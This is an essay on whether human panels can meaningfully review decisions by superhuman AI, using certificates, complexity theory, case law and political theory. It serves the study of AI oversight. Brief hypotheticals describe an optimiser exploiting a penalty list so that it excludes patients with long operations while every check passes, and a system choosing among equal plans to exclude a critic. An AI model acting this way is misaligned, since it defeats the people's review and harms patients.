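# Checking decisions no human could have made: verification, generation and meaningful human review

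## The question and the terms it needs

An appeal is a request for a second person or body to review a decision and change it if it was wrong. Courts, tax offices and benefit agencies all hear appeals in some form, and most of their procedures assume that the reviewer could have made the original decision. Artificial intelligence may break that assumption. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision, to take on part of the work of writing, interpreting and administering law, and notes that such systems can already draft legislation and write opinions much like a judge's. If they come to do this work far better than any person, humans who hear appeals will be reviewing decisions that no human could have made. Whether their review can still accomplish anything depends partly on law and partly on a fact from computer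 science, that checking an answer sometimes takes far less skill and effort than finding it.

Suppose an AI system governs a country and allocates its hospital places. Every few weeks it publishes a plan that sets out who is admitted and when, and which room, operating theatre and nurses they get. With these plans, hospitals treat more people than any human planner has managed with the same staff, and planners who study the plans cannot work out how the system found them. The current plan leaves out a woman waiting for a hip operation. She appeals to a panel of three people, who can overturn that decision. Here the AI system is the *decision-maker* and the panel is the *reviewer*.

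The planning problem is real, although the ruler is imaginary. Ceschia, Rosati and colleagues turned it into a contest for programmers, described in *The Integrated Healthcare Timetabling Competition 2024*. Each case covers two to four weeks and roughly 50 to 500 patients. No surgeon may operate for longer than the day's maximum, men and women may not share a room, and patients on the mandatory list must come in by their due date. Everyone else can wait until the next period. A plan gets penalty points for every optional patient it leaves out, every day of delay, every additional nurse a patient sees, and so on, and the best plan is the one with the fewest points. This is hard even with good software. Guericke, van der Hulst and colleagues (2025), whose team finished third, report in *A hybrid solution approach for the Integrated Healthcare Timetabling Competition 2024* that they could not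 solve the larger cases in one piece within the contest's ten-minute limit and had to break the problem into four parts.

### Why the panel seems to have nothing to offer

One standard reason for allowing appeals is to correct errors. People who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was mistaken. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that a right of appeal uses this knowledge efficiently, because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that somebody contests. Appeals can also influence officials who never face one, because the threat of review leads adjudicators to make better decisions to avoid being appealed (Shavell, 2006, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*).

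Both effects need a second tribunal that can tell a wrong decision from a right one. If it can't, the loser's knowledge is wasted and the threat has no force. In the hospital case, the panel knows far less about planning than the system it reviews, whereas people usually assume that a higher court is at least as good at spotting mistakes as the lower one.

The panel would learn nothing about the woman's case by redoing the decision. Its own plan would be worse than the decision-maker's, and would differ from it whether or not she had suffered an injustice. If the panel imposed its plan anyway, other patients would lose their places because of worse planning.

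The panel could also ask the decision-maker to explain itself. The answer would presumably be fluent and reasonable, but an explanation can be persuasive without giving the real reason for a decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI systems that explain agency decisions to claimants, calls for safeguards to ensure that explanations give the actual reasons rather than after-the-fact justifications "designed to discourage appeals". It fairly adds that explanations by human officials have the same weakness, because nobody can see far into an official's reasoning either. The weakness is worse with a superhuman decision-maker. A system that plans better than any human planner can probably also argue better than any panel, for bad plans as well as good ones, so a panel that accepts every convincing explanation will end up upholding every decision.

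### Finding an answer and checking one

A person can check an answer without redoing the work or trusting whoever did it. Solving a Sudoku can take an evening, but checking a finished grid is quick. Bonato (2018), a mathematician, describes scanning the rows, columns and boxes to see that each digit from 1 to 9 occurs exactly once. A child who could never have solved the puzzle can make these 27 checks, and the result does not depend on who filled in the grid, what method they used, or whether they are honest.

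*Generation* is producing a decision or solution, and *verification* is establishing whether a given one meets a stated standard. For both the Sudoku and the hospital plan, verification is much easier than generation. The contest's organisers provide a small program, the validator, that reads a case and a proposed plan, counts breaches of nine absolute rules and adds up the penalty points. In their sample output, the plan breaks no rules and incurs 219 penalty points, 50 of them for five days of delay at ten points a day. A patient clerk with no talent for planning could do the same work with a pencil, checking, for example, whether any surgeon is over the limit on Tuesday or whether a man and a woman share room 4.

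The filled-in grid can be checked just by looking at it, but often a decision cannot. Suppose the decision-maker claims that the woman's surgeon could not have operated on her on Monday as well as on the two patients already on the list. Nobody can check this from her name on a waiting list. But the decision-maker can add that the two operations take 210 minutes, hers would take 120, and the surgeon has 300 minutes that day. Anyone with the roster can then do the sum. The added information is a *certificate*, which is information supplied with a decision that lets someone check a stated claim about it with far less work than reaching the decision took.

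Certificates are ordinary tools in mathematics and computing. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that proving a very large number is prime takes a great deal of computation, but checking a certificate of the fact takes little time. For some optimisation problems, a powerful machine can find the best solution and a phone can confirm that it is the best. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that return a certificate along with each answer, and a separate checker that accepts or rejects the two together. Users of ordinary programs generally can't tell whether a bug has spoiled the answer. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), one library of such algorithms adopted certificates around 1995, with checkers simple enough that their correctness is evident, and then went several years of heavy use without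 anyone finding an error in the algorithms. A certificate gives the user assurance about a particular output, which is also what an appellant wants, rather than information about how the system performs on average.

### Provers, verifiers and what counts as a good check

Computer scientists describe such situations in terms of a powerful *prover*, which makes a claim, and a weaker *verifier*, which checks the claim without trusting the prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats an AI system as the prover and a person as the verifier. In its running example, the AI system claims that its conference timetable contains no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the timetable has to meet, picks one at random, and checks it against the speakers' and rooms' records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15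 to 10:45, checking the requirement that Lee's sessions don't overlap exposes the clash, whatever the AI system says.

A useful checking procedure has two properties. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover defends it honestly. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a panel that rejects every plan is sound and one that accepts every plan is complete. Soundness protects the woman with the bad hip, and completeness protects the patients who would lose their places if the panel mistakenly rejected a good plan.

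Soundness does not require an honest prover. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, even against a prover that adapts its answers to mislead. Their proof assumes that the person carries out each check correctly with at least some known probability, but they say nobody has yet tested whether people do.

A certificate is checked against the *specification*, an exact statement of what a decision must satisfy. For a Sudoku, the specification fits in a sentence. For the hospital, it consists of the nine absolute rules and the list of penalties. In the organisers' sample, leaving out an optional patient adds 300 points and each day's delay adds ten, so a plan that drops the woman gets the same penalty as one that makes thirty patients wait a day longer. Somebody chose those numbers, and the validator's correct arithmetic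 doesn't show that they are fair.

### What a certificate is not

People easily confuse certificates with explanations. An explanation is meant to help someone understand, while a certificate is meant to be tested. An explanation may contain a certificate, as it would if the decision-maker mentioned the surgeon's 300 minutes, but a certificate may explain nothing. A report of zero violations, for example, doesn't help the woman understand why the plan dropped her and kept her neighbour. A useful way to tell certificates from explanations is to ask whether a false claim could come with one that looks just as good, which is clearly possible for explanations. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model's account of its answer need not describe how it reached the answer, so they ask whether a person can check what the explanation asserts without seeing inside the model.

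Campaigners often ask for access to source code, but Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that it is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Laypeople cannot read code, and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. When a system has learned its rule from data, the code shows how the learning works but not the rule it produced. Even a perfectly clear rule would not settle an appeal, since the person affected could still wonder whether the officials applied that rule to her. A certificate concerns the decision rather than the system behind it, so the panel could check the sum about the surgeon's Monday without knowing what kind of system produced it.

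### The argument

Put together, these ideas suggest that the panel has a job after all. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. A review is meaningful if it can expose a wrong decision and reverse it.
2. Exposing a wrong decision does not require the ability to make a right one.
3. Superhuman decisions can be issued with certificates that people can check.
4. What the certificate proves is what the appellant disputes.

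Therefore appeals against superhuman decisions can stay meaningful.

In the hospital, the decision-maker would have to attach a certificate to its treatment of each patient. If the woman appeals, the panel checks her certificate. If the check fails, the panel cancels the decision, and the decision-maker has to make a new one whose certificate passes. The panel never plans anything itself. The argument looks valid, so any flaw must be in its premises, and each premise has a weakness.

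Judging the value of a review by whether it exposes and reverses mistakes follows the error-correction view of appeals, and has the advantage that we can observe whether a review does this. But this standard is probably not enough, because legal tests of review may require more, and people may also want a hearing from someone accountable for the outcome.

Aristotle treated judging as a different skill from making when he asked, in *Politics*, whether ordinary citizens should call their magistrates to account. The objection was that only a physician can properly judge a physician. He replied that in some arts the maker is not the only or the best judge. The master of a household judges the house better than its builder does, and a steersman judges a tiller better than the man who made it. Aristotle limited the point to arts whose works "are understood by those who do not profess them", and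 a householder also has the advantage of living in the house for years. A hospital plan or a ruling on a tax scheme may be harder for non-experts to judge than a house, because some faults are obvious once somebody points to them but nearly impossible to find, or to rule out, before that.

Decisions about timetables, primes and surgeons' rosters can come with checkable certificates. It is doubtful how far this extends, because these examples all have exact rules. Governments also decide who is a fit parent or what punishment a crime deserves, and nobody has written a specification for those decisions.

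The easiest premise to overlook is probably that the certificate proves the point the appellant disputes. A clean validator report can refute a claim by the woman that the plan broke a rule, but not a claim that a better plan exists with room for her. Gippini Requeijo (2026), in *Improved upper bounds for five IHTC-2024 benchmark instances*, took published plans that broke no rules, several of them the best anyone had found, and improved five by rearranging only the nurses. The gains were about 0.1 per cent, but the new plans still cost between 0.8 and 30 per cent more than the lower bounds, below which no plan's cost can fall. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better plan could close.

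A certificate shows only that a decision meets its specification, given the recorded facts, but many appellants dispute the facts or the specification. A patient may say that the hospital recorded a five-day stay when she needs two, or that 300 points is too few for a year in pain. The same problem occurs in engineering. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook reckons that people who rely on machine-checked proofs are far more likely to have proved the wrong thing than to have met a faulty proof checker. He had looked at formally verified software for preventing aircraft collisions, whose guarantee held if the two aircraft flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude.

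## What makes a human review meaningful

The case for certificates rests on the assumption that a review is meaningful if it can expose a wrong decision and reverse it. Suppose the hospital panel does this perfectly. It checks the certificate that came with the woman's case, finds no fault, and writes to tell her that the plan didn't break any rules. She still doesn't know why she must wait when her neighbour doesn't have to, and nobody she could vote out of office made the choice. Whether she has grounds for complaint depends on whether reviews are meant to catch errors, to give people reasons they can follow, or to keep power under the control of the people subject to it.

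### Errors, reasons and control

A reviewer whose only task is to catch errors can be far less able than the decision-maker. The reviewer needs a standard to test the decision against, the relevant facts, a way to do the test, and the authority to cancel a decision that fails. The reviewer can also rely on an expert, as a judge does by calling in an engineer, provided that someone has the necessary skill.

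Giving reasons requires more of the panel. The American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who hold power must be able to justify what they do in terms accessible to every citizen, a requirement he called *public reason*. Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic justice rather than waiting lists, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies his requirement to government by a superintelligent system. The hospital panel would have to understand the reasons for leaving the woman out and judge whether a reasonable person in her place could accept them. If the true reasons are too complicated for the panel, it can do neither, however carefully it checks the plan against the rules.

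Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere arbitrarily in your life, even if they never do. The usual example is a slave whose master is kind but could stop being kind at any time. On this view, a flawless hospital planner would still dominate its patients if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Pettit thinks state coercion avoids domination only where citizens have an equal share of control over those in power. The panel would therefore need power and independence more than skill. Its cancellations would have to take effect even if the decision-maker objected, and it would have to answer to the patients rather than to the system it reviews. It would still need some skill, because people can contest arbitrary interference only if they can recognise it.

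A panel can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. If it cancelled one plan in ten at random, it would have some power over the decision-maker but would catch errors only by luck. If the decision-maker heard its own appeals and caught every mistake, its errors would be corrected, but patients would have no control.

### Tests that nobody could repeat

In 1980 two air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, James Banks and Harold Faulkner, gave urine samples after their supervisor suspected them of taking drugs. A private laboratory reported traces of cocaine, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed both men. They denied using drugs and asked for the samples so that someone else could test them, but the FAA had let the laboratory discard them. The agency argued that the men could still question the testing methods and cross-examine the laboratory's director.

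In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought this fell far short. It reasoned that the director would obviously be a hostile witness and that his laboratory's results were the only real evidence against the men. The court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled them to test the samples on their own behalf. It threw out the results and reversed the ruling that had upheld their dismissal. The men could benefit from this right without knowing any chemistry, as long as they had the samples and a second laboratory to test them.

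Thirty-five years later a federal judge in Texas applied the same principle to an algorithm. In the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district had begun grading teachers partly on how much their pupils' test scores improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the grades with a program called EVAAS. Roughly, the program compared the average improvement of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. A teacher who scored −2.01 fell in the lowest band and one who scored −1.99 in the band above, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of teachers rated "ineffective".

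The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that nobody outside SAS could check a score. SAS treated its program as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

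The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but it had told teachers that it would not promptly correct them. To change one teacher's information, SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district at the district's expense, and everyone else's results might change. This last point troubled Judge Stephen Smith more than the cost did. If one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher could verify her own only by seeing the data behind everyone's.

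Under earlier rulings, a school district had to tell a teacher why it was dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. Smith agreed with the teachers that *Banks* governed the case. The district had given them general descriptions of the method, but the controllers in *Banks* had received those too. The district also argued that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among several. Smith did not believe that any officer would feel free to disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. If anything, he thought, the teachers had a stronger case than the controllers, because a laboratory can repeat a drug test on the same sample, while no one could independently verify an EVAAS score. He did not think that SAS had to publish its program. If a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn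 the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

Smith denied the district summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on this one claim, so the teachers had not yet won. The two sides settled that October. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

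The teachers lost on everything else. In a footnote, Smith had defined a score as accurate if properly working software had calculated it from the right data by the vendor's own method. Whether it measured good teaching was a separate question. The teachers argued that the scores did not measure good teaching, because they were volatile, disagreed with other measures, and were biased against those who taught certain kinds of classes. Even assuming these criticisms were correct, Smith rejected the constitutional claim, because the Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the aim of having effective teachers. This standard lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Smith also cited a Tennessee case in which the judge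 found 68 per cent confidence in a similar score sufficient.

A certificate would have addressed the teachers' only surviving claim, that they could not check their scores. Cryptographic proofs can show that a program computed a number correctly from the right data without revealing the program or the data, so SAS could in principle have kept its secrets and still given every teacher a proof to check. But the certificate might have left the teachers worse off. They would probably have lost the whole case, because the scores violated their rights by being uncheckable, not by being of doubtful value.

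The district's refusal to recalculate would be a problem for the hospital as well. Suppose the panel discovers that the plan recorded the woman's operation as longer than it is. If the panel orders a new plan, the decision-maker may give her a bed by taking one from another patient, who can then appeal. In any system that allocates a fixed supply, reversing an error may be much harder than exposing it.

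### Should judges review science they could not have done?

Secrecy was the main reason no one could check Houston's scores. In other cases the evidence is public, but judges still can't tell whether the experts have read it correctly. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered oil refiners to cut the lead in petrol, in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The law allowed it to control any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Manufacturers of lead additives and refiners sued. A panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the rules down by two votes to one, but the full court restored them by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

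To reach their decision, the judges had to read a lot of toxicology. One study found that women who lived 3.7 metres from a busy road had about 23 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, while women who lived 38 or 122 metres away had about 17.5. In a second neighbourhood, the same researchers found no significant difference between women who lived 33.5 and 457 metres from a road. The manufacturers said the second result undermined the first. The agency replied that the two results agreed, because most of the lead had left the air within the first 30 metres. Five judges thought this reading was reasonable, but the other four went through the same record and found the evidence inadequate.

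Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but thought that judges should not review scientific evidence themselves, because review by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He argued that when judges with opposing views weigh technical data, they reach plausible-sounding but simplistic judgments, and he gave the original panel's ruling as an example. He wanted courts to police the agency's procedure instead, making it reason in the open so that other scientists and the public could scrutinise the result. He did allow that a court might sometimes find a scientific decision irrational. He also complained that the EPA had left the court to reconstruct what the agency had done and when. He said an agency should organise and digest its record so that judges need not search all of it for the evidence.

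Judge Harold Leventhal, who had also voted with the majority, read this as a proposal to give up. He agreed that the panel had gone too far by substituting its own scientific judgment for the EPA's. But he thought judges could learn enough background, as they already did in patent cases, to tell whether an agency had acted irrationally, and should uphold a rational decision even if they would have decided otherwise. His main argument was that Congress had given agencies very broad authority, and courts had accepted this because they could review how the agencies used it. Judges who approved decisions without understanding them would be endorsing something they had not examined, and he thought having no review would be better than such a "charade".

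The five-to-four vote gives Bazelon some support, since nine intelligent people reading the same evidence divided almost evenly. But Leventhal had the stronger argument about authority, because good procedure can't show that an agency stayed within its powers if nobody looks at what it decided. They also had different views of what review is for. Bazelon mostly wanted to prevent bad decisions, and Leventhal wanted to keep delegated power under control.

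Neither proposal would work well for reviewing a superhuman decision-maker. Bazelon relied on the scientific community to find mistakes that judges would miss, but there may be no human community that can find the mistakes of a system more capable than any of its members. Leventhal relied on judges learning the background, which they can do when human scientists have written it and human experts can explain it. If no human can understand the background, his approach produces the charade he warned against.

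Certificates partly solve this problem, because they let a reviewer test the substance of a decision without mastering the subject. Like the organised record Bazelon demanded, they require the decision-maker to make its decision easy to check. In *Ethyl*, a certificate could have shown that the EPA had calculated its averages correctly, but it isn't obvious what else it could have proved. The case depended on whether the danger was "significant", and the majority treated this as largely a policy judgment, so there was no specification to check the answer against.

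### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that have the person's explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least offer human intervention, a chance for the person to express her view, and a way to contest the decision.

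A government that used an AI system to allocate hospital places would presumably rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. This exception requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. The regulation's preamble states that the safeguards should in any case include human intervention and an explanation, but a preamble guides interpretation and is not binding in the same way. Article 22 also does not specify what the human who intervenes must be able to understand or do.

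The leading case on explanation concerns a woman in Vienna, whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency claimed its method was a trade secret and told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it disclosed showed very good credit, so the Austrian court suspected that the information she had received was untrue. The court's expert proposed giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. He also proposed that the agency list other scores from the six months on either side of hers, so she could verify the information.

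This would have been close to a certificate, but the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because she could not properly use her right to contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

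The American and European courts protect people in different ways. The Houston teachers had a good claim because they could not reproduce a number, whereas CK had a good claim because she could not understand one. Under the ruling in her case, a bare certificate would probably be inadequate for the same reason as a formula, since she could not understand that either. An explanation can sometimes provide both kinds of protection. In the hospital, the decision-maker could tell the woman that her surgeon had 90 minutes left on Monday and that her operation takes 120, which she can understand and the panel can check.

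Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to its structure as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have removed these changes. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament had not done so by 25 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Until the institutions agree, the existing wording of Article 22 applies.

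Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation. If an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision, people adversely affected by it can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right extends to decisions that a human formally took on a machine's advice, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not reach. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission then proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. That leaves the timing of Article 86 uncertain, because it lies outside the chapter on those systems but depends on that chapter's definition of them. Even in full force, Article 86 would not give people a means of testing whether the explanation was true.

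### Do rulers and ruled need similar minds?

All these rules assume that someone can explain the reasons for a decision in words that the person affected, or at least a judge, will understand. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks that theories of government rely on this assumption without ever stating it. Rawls's theory requires citizens who can follow the justifications they receive, and Pettit's requires citizens who can tell when interference is arbitrary. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held the less demanding view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, but even this requires people who can judge the authority's record. Rost concludes that each of these theories assumes *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

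Rost uses central banks to show what this parity makes possible. A bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can question its governors, see whether it has hit its inflation target, and appoint somebody else. If one check is weak, the others compensate. Rost then imagines a superintelligent system that is trying to do its job and has a limited mandate, which human institutions can override or dissolve and must periodically reauthorise. He argues that the checks would still fail together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate what the system does, and they can't. He thinks better institutions could deal with the risk that the system grows beyond its mandate or becomes a single point of failure, but that the failures of public reason and non-domination need new political theory.

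Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that humans could not understand. The reasoning of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and that some American judges consult in sentencing, is hidden because its developer claims trade secrecy. If the developer published it, a diligent reader could understand it, as they could a judge's 200-page opinion. We might not understand a superintelligent system's reasoning even if we could inspect every step. The reasoning behind Houston's scores and CK's credit rating was only hidden, so we can learn little from successful court challenges to them about what would happen with a decision-maker that no human could follow.

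The obvious objection is that Rost has built his conclusion into his premises. If legitimate government requires reasons that citizens can follow, and a superintelligence is by definition something they can't follow, then a superintelligence automatically fails. Rost replies that his framework isn't rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that it is useful to learn which theories depend on rulers and citizens having comparable minds. The mixed results don't help much, since every existing institution has human staff and so passes the test a superintelligence fails. The second reply is better, as his paper is more convincing as a demonstration that our theories of legitimacy have a gap than as a proof that nothing could fill it.

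Rost argues that because overseers can't match the system, they can't evaluate it. Certificates show that this doesn't follow. A child can check a Sudoku solution that she could not have found herself. Her ability to check it depends mainly on whether the claim comes in a form she can test, and has little to do with how her mind compares with the solver's.

He also makes an argument that is harder to answer with certificates. Overseers who judge a system by its results need good measures of those results, and deciding whether the measures capture what people value may take abilities the overseers lack. This seems half right. People don't need to be brilliant planners to object that 300 penalty points are too few for a year in pain, but it is much harder to foresee what a brilliant planner will do with the list of penalties. In the contest organisers' sample, leaving out an optional patient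 carries the same penalty whether the operation takes 30 minutes or three hours. A good enough optimiser would tend to leave out people with long operations, and might do so every time it made a new plan. No one would have chosen this policy, and every certificate would pass. The panel could still discover the problem after a year or so by noticing that most of the people appealing needed long operations, but not by checking individual decisions.

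**Reasons.** A system can find a decision that no human could have found and still justify it in ordinary terms. It can search for a plan by any method, then defend the result by pointing to the surgeon's hours, the due dates and a published list of priorities. Rost argues that a system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways we can't would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways we can, but this overlooks the difference between finding a decision and justifying it.

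How satisfying this is depends on what the woman asks. If she wants to know why her neighbour got a place and she didn't, the panel could swap the two of them and run the validator again. If the penalty rose by 40 points, that would be a reason of sorts, and it would help to meet a requirement that Rost takes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, that institutions treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. But it covers only one alternative. A complete rearrangement might have had room for both patients, and the decision-maker's reason for not choosing such a plan could involve thousands of small trade-offs that no one can survey. The Court of Justice also requires an account of the principles *actually* applied, and a justification that checks out may have nothing to do with why the system chose this plan. Where nobody can write down the standard at all, as with choosing the best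 home for a child, the decision-maker has nothing to certify and Rost's objection stands.

Certificates help least with control. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. Proving each decision correct doesn't give anyone that right either. A specification also leaves room for arbitrary power. Suppose that forty different plans obey every rule and have the same penalty score, and that the woman has publicly criticised the system. The system could pick one of the plans that leave her out. Her certificate would be correct, but she would clearly be a victim of domination in Pettit's sense. The hospital could prevent this by drawing lots among the equally good plans, but only if somebody knew that there were forty, and the system making the decision is best placed to find them.

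Rost also points out that a formal power to override a system is of little use if nobody has the practical capacity to exercise it. A certificate requirement might help here, depending on who carries out the decisions. The law could deny a plan any force until its certificates pass, and require hospital staff to ignore any plan the panel has cancelled. Nurses and porters would only have to know whether the panel had approved the plan, without having to understand it or judge the system's motives, and the decision-maker would have to satisfy the panel to get anything done. This would stop working if machines ran the wards too, or if the decision-maker could write the list of penalties.

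## When checking a decision is easier than making it

One premise of the argument for certificates is that someone can expose a wrong decision without being able to make a right one. A child can check a Sudoku she could not solve, but people design Sudokus to be easy to check. For half a century, computer scientists have sorted problems by how hard they are to solve and to check, and their results support the premise much better for some decisions than for others.

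### Problems with short certificates

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a boss at Facebook's parent company who asks you to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. You could try every group of 300, but there are far more such groups than atoms in the universe, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. If a colleague gives you a list of 300 names, though, you can check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs, which takes about three working weeks at ten seconds per pair.

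The list of names is a short certificate. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if, whenever the answer is yes, some certificate lets a computer confirm it in *polynomial time*. The number of steps then grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer a question quickly doesn't need the certificate. *P versus NP* is the question whether the two classes are the same, which amounts to asking whether finding a solution can ever take more than polynomial time when checking one does not.

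If checking a decision is easier than making it, the difference is in how long each takes. Anyone who can check solutions can also find one by trying each candidate until one passes, provided the list of candidates is finite. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of this for software: finding true statements about a program and checking given ones are equivalent problems when there are finitely many possible statements and time is ignored. But a hospital that must choose which of 100 elective patients to admit has about 10³⁰ possible choices, and no computer could go through them all.

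P versus NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Most researchers believe P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 per cent, up from 95 per cent before AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved a simpler algebraic version of the conjecture that November. He thought a proof of the full conjecture might come at any time. Fortnow also believes P and NP differ, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

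Whether P equals NP matters little for appeals, because a panel needs decisions to be easy to check, however hard they are to find. A proof that P equals NP would not invalidate any certificate that passes today.

The formal answer might not settle much in practice either. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use. A smaller result already has a similar limitation. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of choices. 3-SAT asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three choices each. OpenAI's algorithm does better than exponential time in theory, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices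 and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities.

P could also differ from NP while computers solve most of the cases people care about. The hardest problems in NP are the *NP-complete* ones, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that modern tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of such problems, including the kind of planning a hospital does. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), he asked what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do by other means. A superhuman planner could therefore exist even if P differs from NP.

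Complexity theory also measures effort in a computer's steps, and a panel of three people works much more slowly. A computer can easily look up 44,850 pairs, but a person would find it very tedious. In the theory, checking is never harder than finding, because a verifier could always ignore the certificate and run the prover's own method. This guarantee doesn't help a human panel, which cannot run a superhuman system's method in its head.

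### Did we only pick the easy cases?

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that P versus NP has misled people. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, this shows only that checking is easier than finding among those problems, which is a much weaker result than a general rule.

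He gives an example of the reverse, where generation is trivial but verification is impossible in general. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Anybody can write a program that halts, such as one that just prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, whose hopes for AI rest partly on people delegating work to AI systems and checking the results, replied under the post. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and is given one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. He can't tell whether it halts, but he doesn't have to, because he can reject it and ask for another. Writing a program that obviously halts is easy, so an honest programmer loses little if he rejects every program he can't check.

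The programmer could also supply a certificate. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a program that halts always has one, which is the number of steps it takes. The reviewer can check it by running the program for that many steps and seeing whether it has stopped. If the number is so large that nobody has time to do this, the reviewer can send the program back again.

Another commenter under Wentworth's post suggested a better example of easy generation and hard verification. Multiplying two primes is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes. Verification is hard here because the maker has withheld the factors. If the maker of 8,633 also tells you that it is 89 times 97, you only need to do the multiplication and check that 89 and 97 are prime.

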